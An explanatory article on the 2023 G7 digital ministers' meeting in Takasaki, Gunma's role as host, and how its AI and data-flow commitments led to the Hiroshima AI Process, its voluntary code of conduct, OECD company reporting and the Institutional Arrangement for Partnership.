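# The 2023 G7 digital ministers' meeting in Takasaki and Gunma Prefecture's own use of generative AI

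## What was the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Takasaki?

The 2023 G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting brought together the ministers in charge of digital policy in the Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of wealthy democracies. They met on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, a city in Gunma Prefecture about 100 kilometres north-west of Tokyo. The meeting was one of a series that Japan hosted around the G7 leaders' summit in Hiroshima that May. It ended with a political statement, the Takasaki declaration, with five annexes on data, networks, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). In the declaration, the ministers called for risk-based AI rules, which are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. They also planned the talks on generative AI that the leaders launched three weeks later as the Hiroshima AI Process.

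### The G7 and the force of its declarations

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. Six of these countries held the first summit in 1975, at the Château de Rambouillet in France, after the first oil crisis and amid trouble with fixed exchange rates. Canada joined the next year and the EU has attended since 1977, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *G7* (2026). The group initially focused on finance but has since added ministers' meetings on foreign affairs, health, energy, digital policy and other fields. Which meetings are held depends on each year's presidency.

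The G7 has no charter or secretariat. Its presidency rotates among the members every year, and the government that holds it sets the agenda and organises the meetings. Ministers and the leaders' envoys, known as sherpas, work out policy before the leaders meet, according to *What Does the G7 Do?* by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and scheduled fifteen in-person ministerial meetings, more than in any of its earlier presidencies (The Japan Times, 2023). At these meetings, the ministers responsible for a policy field agree on wording and projects, which the leaders can then adopt, change or leave alone. The digital ministers ended the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) by encouraging the leaders at the Hiroshima summit to "take note of our discussions".

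The G7 is an unofficial forum whose resolutions have no "direct legal effect", according to the German Federal Government's *Interesting facts about the G7*. Ministers do not conclude treaties at G7 meetings, and parliaments do not ratify what they write. National governments are mainly responsible for putting G7 texts into practice, according to the International Bureau, which supports Germany's research ministry in G7 and G20 work. The members decide by unanimous agreement, never by majority vote, which mattered in Takasaki because it lets each member keep out wording it dislikes.

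Opinions differ on how much such promises matter. The German Federal Government argues that G7 decisions still have great political impact because voters at home judge leaders by what they agreed to. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that critics say the group often fails to follow through.

### Chairs, guests and themes

The ministers met at G Messe Gunma, the prefecture's convention centre. Three Japanese ministers co-chaired the meeting, one for each of the national bodies that held it: Taro Kono for the Digital Agency, Takeaki Matsumoto for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and Yasutoshi Nishimura for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. They invited India, Indonesia and Ukraine as guests. Five international organisations also attended: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Telecommunication Union, the United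 Nations, the World Bank Group and the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia.

The guest list had a political purpose. The G7 ministers opened their declaration by condemning Russia's war against Ukraine, and a Ukrainian deputy minister told the meeting how Ukraine was using its digital services in wartime. Kono said in *April 30th Press Conference* that India and Indonesia were there because the G7 wanted to hear from the Global South and hoped to interest more countries in Japan's ideas on data.

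AI was one of six themes. The table lists each theme with its annex and its main result, as summarised in *Results of G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

| Theme | Main result | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border data flows and Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Japan's proposal for free but protected data flows | Endorsement of a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership | 1: *Priorities and Operationalisation of the DFFT* |
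| Secure and resilient digital infrastructure | A shared vision of the networks that will follow 5G, and a plan for sturdier ones | 2: *G7 Vision for future networks in the Beyond 5G/6G era*; 3: *G7 Action Plan for Building a Secure and Resilient Network Infrastructure* |
| Internet governance | A plan to keep the internet open and in one piece | 4: *G7 Action Plan for Open, Free, Global, Interoperable, Reliable, and Secure Internet* |
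| Emerging and disruptive technologies | Cooperation on security across supply chains, including more openness about software components | None |
| Responsible AI and global AI governance | An action plan on AI tools, and a plan for G7 talks on generative AI | 5: *G7 Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI* |
| Digital competition | A summit of competition authorities and policymakers in autumn 2023 | None |

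### Gunma as host

National ministries ran the talks, and the prefecture and its cities looked after the visitors. Gunma is an inland prefecture of 1.9 million people known for its hot springs. The prefectural government and a group of members of Japan's parliament had campaigned for it to host the meeting, according to Gunma Prefecture's *Ｇ７群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合開催推進協議会 設立趣意書（案）*, the draft founding statement of the local host council. The prefecture wanted to become one of the most digitally advanced in Japan, and it expected the meeting to speed up its efforts to solve local problems with technology. It also saw a chance to advertise its hot springs and food abroad. The council's founders added that the meeting must not be a one-off event.

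Gunma may also have been chosen partly because Maebashi, the prefectural capital, had developed a digital identity system called Mebuku ID. The chief planner of Maebashi's digital city programme, who was not a neutral source, told visiting journalists in March 2023 that the system had helped Gunma win the meeting, according to the Foreign Press Center Japan.

The host council held its founding session on 28 October 2022. Its 30 members included business, tourism, farming and medical associations, universities, local governments and the police. Governor Ichita Yamamoto chaired it, with the mayors of Takasaki, Maebashi and Shibukawa as deputies. Yamamoto visited the G7 embassies in Tokyo that November, and nine embassy staff came to inspect the venue and hotels in December, according to the January issue of Gunma Prefecture's *Ｇ７群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合開催推進協議会通信* (2023), the council's newsletter.

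The council's largest event was a reception on 28 April in the hot-spring resort of Ikaho. About 220 people came, including ministers, officials and company representatives. According to the June issue of Gunma Prefecture's newsletter (2023), Yamamoto was master of ceremonies, speaking English throughout, and the hosts served local beef and sake from 21 Gunma breweries. Earlier in the month the council had held a "school summit", where high school pupils drew up their own declaration on technology and well-being. Their representatives presented it to the delegations at the opening session and handed it to Kono. The council also arranged a display of local crafts and gifts for the delegates, and 23 volunteers helped as interpreters.

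The national government ran two of the side events itself: the ministers' dinner in Maebashi on 29 April, and a three-day technology exhibition at the venue, where about 100 companies and organisations showed their work and the public made more than 4,200 visits. At the closing press conference, Kono thanked the governor for his hospitality. Gunma's government took no part in drafting the agreement on data flows, which Kono credited to officials who had worked through the night and to the ministers' political decisions.

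### The G7's earlier work on AI

The ministers presented their AI commitments as the next step in seven years of work. "In 2016, we initiated an international discussion on AI principles," they wrote, adding that this discussion had helped lead to the OECD AI Principles of 2019.

That discussion began in 2016, when Japan had last held the presidency, at a meeting of information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, proposed eight draft principles for AI research and development, including human control over AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. Tsuchiya (2018), in a presentation to a UN forum on the information society, reported that the other countries agreed to lead international discussions with such guidelines in view, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. According to The Japan Times (2016), Takaichi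 claimed on the day only that there was general support for further discussion. *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records the principles only as a Japanese proposal. On any of these accounts, the G7 agreed in 2016 to hold discussions, and the principles came later and from elsewhere.

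The principles came from the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, which adopted them in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of them describe trustworthy AI. It should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five recommendations to governments follow, covering research, the wider environment for AI, policy, skills and international cooperation. The OECD revised the text in May 2024, and 47 governments and other jurisdictions, including the EU, now adhere to it.

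The principles are not binding either. The OECD staff paper *Evolving with innovation* defends this as a strength, since each government can fit the principles to its own law at a manageable pace. But two governments can both adhere to the principles and still write very different rules, as the G7 members were doing by 2023.

The third step was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fourteen countries, including all the G7 members and India, founded with the EU in June 2020. The founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and applied projects, and set up expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation, according to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start, and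 the two merged their AI work in July 2024, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. In Takasaki, the ministers wanted the OECD to analyse policy on generative AI and GPAI to run practical projects.

### ChatGPT and the talks

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request, after learning patterns from a very large amount of existing material. A large language model is a type of generative AI that learns from vast amounts of writing to read, write and converse in ordinary language. ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, made the technology familiar to the general public after the US company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025).

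Five months later, talk about ChatGPT "dominated" the meeting, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report that Asia News Network (2023) carried. One attendee told the newspaper that every minister had spoken about AI, and another called the discussions "very intense". The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, ‘responsible AI’* reported that privacy, copyright and leaks of information came up. Kono worried that a model that learns from fake data can produce fake news.

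Recent events in Europe added to the pressure. Italy, a G7 member, had taken ChatGPT offline in March over a possible breach of data protection rules, and lifted the ban on 28 April, the day before the talks began. On 27 April, EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of the AI Act that included copyright measures for generative AI, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2023).

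Generative AI is a much smaller part of the declaration than it was of the talks. Only one of the ten paragraphs on AI is about generative AI, and in it the ministers promise further discussion. Officials already had drafts by mid-April, and most of the AI text continues work on standards and trustworthiness that began before ChatGPT existed.

### Different approaches to AI rules

The G7 members agreed on the aims of AI policy much more than on the means. The EU, to which France, Germany and Italy belong, was preparing a binding law. *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the European Commission's 2021 draft, which sorted AI systems into four levels of risk with duties to match. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice president, told Reuters that the EU would reach political agreement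 on the law within the year. EU members differed on how strict to be. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, said that France would make some exceptions for small developers, and rejected a pause in AI development.

Canada's government had also proposed a law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in June 2022. It would require risk management for high-impact systems. In the United States, members of both houses of Congress had introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in February 2022, according to the CSIS report, as quoted by the technology news site OODA Loop. The Yomiuri nevertheless counted the US with Japan among the countries wary of regulation, though it noted that the Justice Department and other agencies had begun to monitor how companies develop and use AI.

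Japan preferred guidelines and had taken no direct steps to regulate AI. Its government was promising support for companies and public bodies that adopted the technology. Before the talks, Nishimura said Japan hoped the G7 would agree on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". Japan has largely kept to that approach. Its later AI Promotion Act carries no direct penalties and works alongside non-binding guidelines, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*.

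These differences shaped the wording of the declaration. In mid-April, the Yomiuri obtained drafts in which the G7 would aim for consistent AI rules. Its sources said that Europe, which had the strictest plans, strongly resisted. According to the newspaper, the Europeans feared that Japan and the United States would weaken a common standard and leave the EU less free to impose its own. The sources are anonymous and the motive is the newspaper's inference, but it makes sense because the G7 decides by unanimity, so common rules can go no further than the most reluctant member will accept.

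A phrase about evaluating AI models under common standards was also removed before the ministers adopted the text, leaving the weaker statement that technical standards and other tools "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". The ministers accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", and at Japan's initiative they settled on the word "interoperability", meaning that different countries' rules or tools can work together without being identical.

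## What did the ministers commit to on AI, and how did that lead to the Hiroshima AI Process?

The ministers made few firm commitments on AI in Takasaki. They mostly restated principles, and their only plan for generative AI was to hold more talks. The G7 leaders turned that plan into the Hiroshima AI Process on 20 May 2023. By the end of the year, the G7 had agreed on twelve guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on how they apply the code.

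### The AI paragraphs

The G7 ministers reaffirmed their commitment to "human-centric and trustworthy AI" based on the OECD AI Principles, a non-binding standard from 2019. They also opposed the misuse of AI to undermine democratic values, suppress freedom of expression or threaten human rights, without naming any country or company. In CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, Hiroki Habuka read this passage together with the leaders' text from Hiroshima and concluded that the G7 worried more about harmful content than about weaknesses of AI itself, such as unpredictable or unexplainable results.

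The ministers accepted that members could use different policy instruments, and wrote that AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based and forward-looking" and leave room for developing and using AI. They added that rules should suit the context in which people use a system, including the sector, place and culture. The same program could therefore be subject to different rules in a hospital and in a shop, or in Canada and in Japan.

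The declaration has no legal force, so the strength of each commitment depends largely on its verb. The table groups the main verbs by what the ministers undertook to do.

| Wording | Subject | Undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| "We reaffirm", "we reassert" | Trustworthy AI; human-centric and risk-based policy | None beyond positions they already held |
| "We recognise", "we stress" | The speed of AI development; the need for international discussion | None |
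| "We support", "we commend" | Tools for trustworthy AI; the OECD's comparison of AI frameworks | Backing for work by other bodies |
| "We are committed to", "we resolve to" | Wider participation in standard-setting; promotion of international technical standards | Action, with no date or budget |
| "We plan to convene" | G7 discussions on generative AI | Meetings, with no date |
| "We endorse" | The action plan on AI tools | Joint work described in an annex |

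The ministers defined no tiers of risk, placed no duties on developers and created no means of enforcement. Their only indication of timing for AI was "in the near term", although in the same declaration they scheduled a summit on digital competition for autumn 2023. The nearest they came to a demand on AI companies was a line in the opening paragraphs about the need for technology companies "to behave responsibly".

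### What "risk-based" leaves open

The press paid most attention to the words "risk-based". Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023) called the agreement "a landmark for how major countries govern AI". Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission told Reuters that the meeting showed "we are definitely not alone in this".

But governments mean different things by the term. As Habuka explained in the CSIS commentary, the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act depend on a system's purpose and on who uses it. For example, social scoring by governments falls into the "unacceptable" category. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework, an organisation assesses each system separately by the likelihood and severity of harm.

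Suppose a company wants to use a program that ranks job applicants. The EU's draft law treated recruitment software as high-risk. The program's supplier would have to manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible before selling it, and could be fined if it didn't. Under voluntary guidance, the company would judge the risk itself. It might test the rankings for bias against women or older applicants, or decide that a recruiter's final check was enough. Laws against discrimination would still apply, but no AI rule would require a bias test. Both governments could call their policy risk-based. Habuka concluded that the term's shared meaning may be little more than the idea that regulation should be necessary and proportionate.

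### The five principles for emerging technologies

Press reports also attributed to the ministers five principles for governing emerging technologies such as AI: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights, and making use of innovation. The list comes from one sentence in another part of the declaration, on emerging and disruptive technologies. The ministers called only the first four "principles", and wrote of putting them into practice "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation".

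To do so, they saw a need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance", in which officials revise rules often as technology changes and share the work of governing with companies, experts and the public. The idea came from the Taskforce on Governance for a Digitalized Society, a group of academics and practitioners from G7 countries. According to CSIS, the taskforce had proposed a package that included reliable certification, liability rules and legal remedies for people harmed. The ministers adopted none of these measures, but they cautiously endorsed the taskforce's input by acknowledging "the need for a possible common approach" based on it.

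This passage was closer to Japan's wish for flexible governance than to the EU's plans for a detailed law. The Hiroshima AI Process, however, developed from the paragraph on generative AI.

### From planned talks to the leaders' mandate

In that paragraph, the G7 ministers recognised a need to take stock of generative AI and to keep promoting safety and trust. They listed five topics that their future discussions "could include":

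- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- disinformation, including manipulation of information by foreign actors
- responsible use

Three weeks later, the G7 leaders took up the plan in their communiqué of 20 May 2023. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) reproduces the main points of both the ministers' and the leaders' texts. Teramura and Iida work for Japan's communications ministry, and Iida chairs the group of countries that supports the process. eNCA's *G7 calls for 'responsible' use of generative AI* quotes more of the leaders' wording.

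| | Ministers, 30 April 2023 | Leaders, 20 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When to take stock | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
| Next step | "plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
| Form | Not specified | A G7 working group |
| Time limit | None | Discussions by the end of 2023 |
| Topics | The five listed above | The same five |
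| Partners | The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI | The same two |

The ministers had therefore written the agenda almost word for word. The topics differ only in emphasis, since the leaders put foreign manipulation first, while the ministers had treated it as a kind of disinformation. The leaders added the name, the working group and the time limit.

This supports the claim that Takasaki laid the groundwork for the process but does not prove that the process depended on the meeting. Japan chaired the G7 on both occasions, and its officials were probably preparing the two texts at the same time. ChatGPT was in the news every day, so the leaders might well have called for talks without the Takasaki meeting. Neither text mentioned a code of conduct or company reports.

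### The principles and the code of conduct

On 26 May, Japan announced that officials would hold their first working-level talks under the leaders' mandate the following week, according to Reuters' *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (2023). Over the summer, the OECD drafted a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, using input from the working group. G7 members' main concerns included transparency, disinformation and intellectual property, which were on the Takasaki list, as well as privacy, fairness, security and safety, which were not.

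The ministers discussed the report online on 7 September 2023. In a G7 statement that day, they described their work as "building on the discussions" in Takasaki, but they went much further. They committed to developing guiding principles and an international code of conduct, which they called "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They also widened the subject from generative AI to "advanced AI systems", including foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The statement contained ten draft principles for developers.

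On 30 October, the leaders welcomed a final set of eleven principles and the code of conduct. The code sets out specific actions for each principle. In December, the ministers added a twelfth principle and extended the set to everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI, where appropriate. Based on the outline by Teramura and Iida, the twelve are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's development and use.
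2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Report publicly what systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
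7. Where technically feasible, use watermarks or other methods that let people recognise AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address global challenges such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Take suitable measures on input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.
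12. Promote responsible use, for example by improving people's digital literacy.

All five Takasaki topics have a counterpart among the principles: governance in the fifth, transparency in the third, disinformation in the seventh, intellectual property in the eleventh and responsible use in the twelfth. Copyright was nearly left out, as none of the ten draft principles covered it and in September the ministers promised only to keep considering it. The ministers had mentioned safety in Takasaki as a general aim, but their list included no counterpart to the principles on testing, incidents and security, so most of the code's safety measures for developers were new.

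The G7 also changed some of the September wording. It added incident reporting to the fourth principle, but qualified the seventh with "where technically feasible" and removed environmental risks from the eighth.

In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers completed the framework on 1 December. It combined the OECD report, the principles and the code with joint projects, such as research on technical ways to counter disinformation.

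### Reports by companies

The code set out commitments for companies, but in 2023 there was no common way to see how they had acted on them. Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and made wider use of the code a priority. G7 members asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024). Companies tested a questionnaire that year, and the G7 settled the final version in December. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

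Participating organisations answer multiple-choice and open questions in seven areas, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full and invites an update each year. It states in a disclaimer that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Taking part does not certify that an organisation complies with the code. Readers can compare what companies say about themselves, but need other sources to check whether it is true.

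The OECD launched a simpler second version on 28 May 2026, alongside that year's meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). Model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI now each get different questions, and the new version takes account of AI agents. The OECD particularly wanted to attract small and medium-sized companies.

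According to the OECD list, 44 organisations had published 60 reports by 19 November 2026, with 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in both years. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer appears on the list. Many of the other participants, such as the Paris public transport operator RATP and a South Korean school, do not build advanced models, so the total is a poor measure of how many leading developers follow the code.

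Participation has grown unevenly. Nineteen organisations reported for the first time in 2026, and ten of them were French, in the year France held the G7 presidency. Nine of the 25 that reported in 2025 had not reported again. More than 50 organisations, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, had pledged in May to use the new version, but neither Amazon nor Mistral had published a report in 2026 by that date. Organisations can submit reports at any time, so some may simply be late.

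### The Friends Group

Japan also looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting, with more than 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By March 2026 it had 66 members, including the EU, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). An associated Partners' Community had 38 organisations, including companies and international bodies.

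Member governments are expected only to support the "spirit" of the principles and the code, and they meet to exchange information. At the March meeting in Tokyo, 34 of the 66 members took part, and Brazil observed. They announced an action plan for the coming year, which is also voluntary. The World Bank announced at the meeting an AI academy for the Global South and other countries, which may matter more to some members than the code does.

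At a meeting in Paris in May 2026, G7 ministers reaffirmed their support for the Hiroshima AI Process, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at their Evian summit that June, which would give other countries access to advanced US models. They also asked experts to study how such models could affect financial stability and jobs.

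### The dispute over voluntary commitments

The main criticism of the outcome is that nobody has to comply. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Ichikawa (2025) argued that voluntary guidelines in Japan mainly reduce unintentional risks at large companies. They often fail to reach smaller companies, and malicious actors ignore them. Ichikawa still thought guidelines could work in Japan, because most businesses there accept and follow such norms. That defence is much weaker for an international code, which also has to influence companies in countries without this custom.

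Takemi, a University of Tokyo researcher who has advised the Japanese government, defended the process in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* as a way to build agreement among governments that were choosing between binding laws, voluntary commitments and state-led oversight. The paper argued that questionnaires, consultations and meetings gave participants a shared vocabulary and comparable practices. On this view, the G7 had to start with something every member could accept.

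That argument is convincing for 2023, because the G7 needs unanimity and a binding code would have required Japan's consent. Under the ministers' September statement, each government could apply the principles through "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments" or a mixture. The EU could therefore accept the code and continue with its law. In April 2024, Japan published guidelines for business that are also non-binding and, according to Ichikawa, were in line with the code.

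The code is voluntary because it needed agreement, but that does not show that it works. The second version of the questionnaire may help with one of the weaknesses Ichikawa described, since more small companies have begun to report, but it can do little about developers that do not take part. Because the OECD does not check the answers, the reports cannot show whether companies changed their practices or only described existing ones.

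## How were different national rules on AI and data meant to work together?

For both AI and data, the ministers planned for each G7 member to keep its own rules while the members looked for ways to make them compatible. For AI, they planned to rely on technical standards and on shared ways of testing and auditing systems. For data, they endorsed a new body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP), which was formed at the OECD at the end of 2023. Its expert groups have since held workshops and studied obstacles, but companies still face different rules in each country when they send data abroad.

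### Compatible rules instead of common ones

On data, the G7 ministers in Takasaki recognised "our varied approaches to data governance" and undertook to build on what existing rules already had in common. For neither data nor AI did they go as far as committing to adopt the same rules, or to accept each other's approvals so that a product that passed a test in Canada could go on sale in France without another one. A member could carry out both the AI and data plans in full without changing any laws.

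Interoperability was the main subject of the officials' preparatory work on AI, according to *Greetings from Hosting Government*, a presentation by Nishigata, a director at Japan's communications ministry. The G7 working group discussed how national AI frameworks could work together, what standards bodies should do, and which tools could help.

### The action plan on AI tools

In Annex 5, the G7 (2023) ministers set out a plan for tools that work across borders, to build trust in AI and leave room for innovation. They used "tools" to mean laws, voluntary frameworks, technical standards and methods of checking a system, such as audits.

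The second paragraph is about standards, and it is the most specific. A technical standard is an agreed description of how to do something, such as manage the risks of an AI system or measure its accuracy. Many AI standards come from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Experts, many of them from companies, draft the text in committees, and national standards bodies vote on it. The ministers resolved to do three things:

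- tell more people that this work is going on
- help them learn how to take part
- encourage organisations to adopt the finished standards

In the declaration, the ministers put "special emphasis" on including small firms, academia and wider society in developing standards. Committee work takes years, and a large company can spare staff for it much more easily than a start-up can. The ministers also wanted the private sector to lead the process, which was close to what industry had asked for. Before the meeting, Tech7, which represents the technology industry in the G7 countries, had urged them to respect industry-led standards, especially those of ISO and IEC. Tech7 also supported cross-border "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies could test AI supervised by regulators from several countries, but the ministers left these out of the AI plan.

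The ministers promised to "endeavor to promote dialogue" through a G7 workshop or roundtable. Experts would compare approaches to risk management, auditing and "potential certification schemes", and suggest how to support small firms that operate internationally. The ministers also welcomed work on metrics and tools with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and sought to help developing and emerging economies adopt the OECD AI Principles.

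The plan has no targets, and the ministers did not say who would hold the workshop or when. This makes it hard to tell when any of the three actions on standards would be complete.

Work on comparing frameworks and writing standards continued after the meeting. The ministers had commended the OECD for mapping what AI frameworks had in common, and in November 2023 the OECD published a comparison of frameworks for managing AI risk. It found that the frameworks followed similar steps, even where the details differed. That December, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and companies can now have an outside auditor certify that they meet it. Both projects were under way before Takasaki, so little of this progress was due to the action plan.

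A certificate under the new standard shows that a company is well run, but it does not prove that a particular product is safe. The EU's AI Act regulates individual products, so the European Commission asked European standards bodies to write separate standards for it.

### One product in three markets

Suppose a twenty-person firm in Osaka makes a program that estimates whether someone will repay a loan, and sells it to lenders in Japan, Germany and the United States. Each lender wants to know what data the firm used, how accurate the program is, whether it treats women and men differently, and who fixes it when it fails. Without a shared standard, the firm answers three questionnaires and may pay for three audits that check mostly the same things.

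If all three lenders accepted one standard, a single audit could cover the firm's risk management, security and record-keeping. The firm could also use one method to test for bias. It would still have to run the test on data from each country, because a program that is fair to applicants in Osaka may be unfair to those in Hamburg or Chicago.

The legal duties would remain:

- In Germany, the EU's AI Act treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, like recruitment software, so the firm must meet the Act's requirements for such systems once they apply.
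- In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give the specific reasons, so the program has to produce reasons that the lender can pass on.
- In Japan, the law on personal information limits how the firm and the lender may use applicants' data.

A shared standard might supply some of the evidence for each of these duties, but a regulator would decide whether it was enough. The certificate would also save the firm little if lenders such as the German bank insisted on their own audits. This is why the ministers' third action, encouraging adoption, matters more than the other two.

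### Why data needed its own plan

The plan for data was based on Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), the idea that data should cross borders freely where privacy, security and intellectual property are protected. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed it in Davos in January 2019, and the leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Russia, took it up in Osaka that June.

Kono, Japan's digital minister at the time, used the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu to explain the problem. Komatsu's construction machines carry sensors that report operating status, maintenance needs, fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions, and the company uses this data to advise customers on when to service a machine or change parts. Kono (2024) pointed out that a country can prevent such a service through data localisation rules, which keep data within its borders. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation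 (GDPR) allows transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area with safeguards, which take companies time and money to arrange, so Kono overstated the restriction when he wrote that the regulation "essentially bars" such transfers.

OECD researchers estimated that a complete fragmentation of data flows could reduce global GDP by 4.5%, while open rules with safeguards could raise it by 1.7%, according to The Living Library's *Economic implications of data regulation*. No government is proposing complete fragmentation, but the estimated gain from open rules with safeguards supports Japan's argument that trust and the free flow of data can go together.

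After Osaka, the G7 turned the idea into work programmes. In 2021, under the British presidency, it adopted a roadmap covering data localisation, cooperation between regulators, governments' access to data, and data sharing in priority sectors. In 2022, under the German presidency, it added an action plan. The G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* (2023) lists the plan's five tasks as collecting better evidence, building on what the members' rules have in common, continuing cooperation between regulators, promoting DFFT in digital trade, and sharing knowledge about international data spaces, which let companies exchange data on agreed terms.

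None of this created a permanent body for the work. In Takasaki, the ministers recognised "potential gaps in international governance", in particular because data involves so many policy fields. Kono (2025) explained in *Data Free Flow with Trust* that officials for trade, privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property had each handled data flows in their own way, with nobody coordinating them. Kono added that the usual trade bargaining, in which each side opens its market in return for the other's, suits data badly because any number of people can use the same data at once, yet companies often prefer to keep it to themselves. Companies and universities also hold much of the technical knowledge, so a forum of governments alone would not be enough.

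### The Institutional Arrangement for Partnership

The ministers' remedy was the IAP, which they endorsed "to bring governments and stakeholders together". They said its work should be "principles-based, solutions-oriented, evidence-based, multistakeholder and cross-sectoral". In practice, specialists from different fields would work on particular problems and propose solutions, which governments could adopt or ignore because the IAP has no power to make rules.

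In Annex 1, the G7 (2023) ministers asked the IAP to consider compatible policies and tools, the main obstacles to data flows, new technology, and legal devices such as model contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms in which the company receiving data promises to protect it. The IAP's proposals had to be "in full compliance with existing regulatory requirements", so they could help a company comply with a privacy law but not avoid it.

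The ministers also asked it to pay particular attention to the four subjects of the 2021 roadmap:

- **Data localisation.** The G7 should better understand its economic and social effects. Tech7 had asked for much more, namely that governments refrain from unjustified localisation measures.
- **Regulatory cooperation.** The G7 should identify what members' rules on data transfers have in common and make information about the rules easier to find.
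- **Government access.** More countries should sign up to an OECD declaration on safeguards for when police and security agencies obtain personal data from companies. The IAP should also develop a shared understanding of how to prevent arbitrary or disproportionate access.
- **Data sharing.** Like-minded countries should agree on how to share data in fields such as health, climate and transport.

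The annex does not fix the membership. By December 2023, the G7 wanted experts from governments, data protection authorities, business, civil society, universities and the technical community. The ministers considered the OECD "well-suited" to the work because it already dealt with privacy and data policy.

Japan's Digital Agency wrote in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023) that the G7 had agreed for the first time on an international framework with a permanent secretariat. Neither the declaration nor Annex 1 mentions a secretariat, but the G7 gave the IAP one by placing it at the OECD.

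### What the OECD set up

The ministers had hoped to launch the IAP "in the coming months". OECD members approved it in December 2023, according to slides that Japan's Digital Agency showed to business leaders and academics, *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026). The IAP has two parts. The Digital Policy Committee, an existing OECD committee of governments, turns results into policy. The new DFFT Expert Community brings officials together with outside experts in working groups.

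The slides date the Expert Community to December 2024, which must be a slip. The Digital Agency's *Digital Minister Kono attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2024*, published in May 2024, already described it as "launched last December", and one of the community's experts had joined in April 2024, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *OECD Expert Community*.

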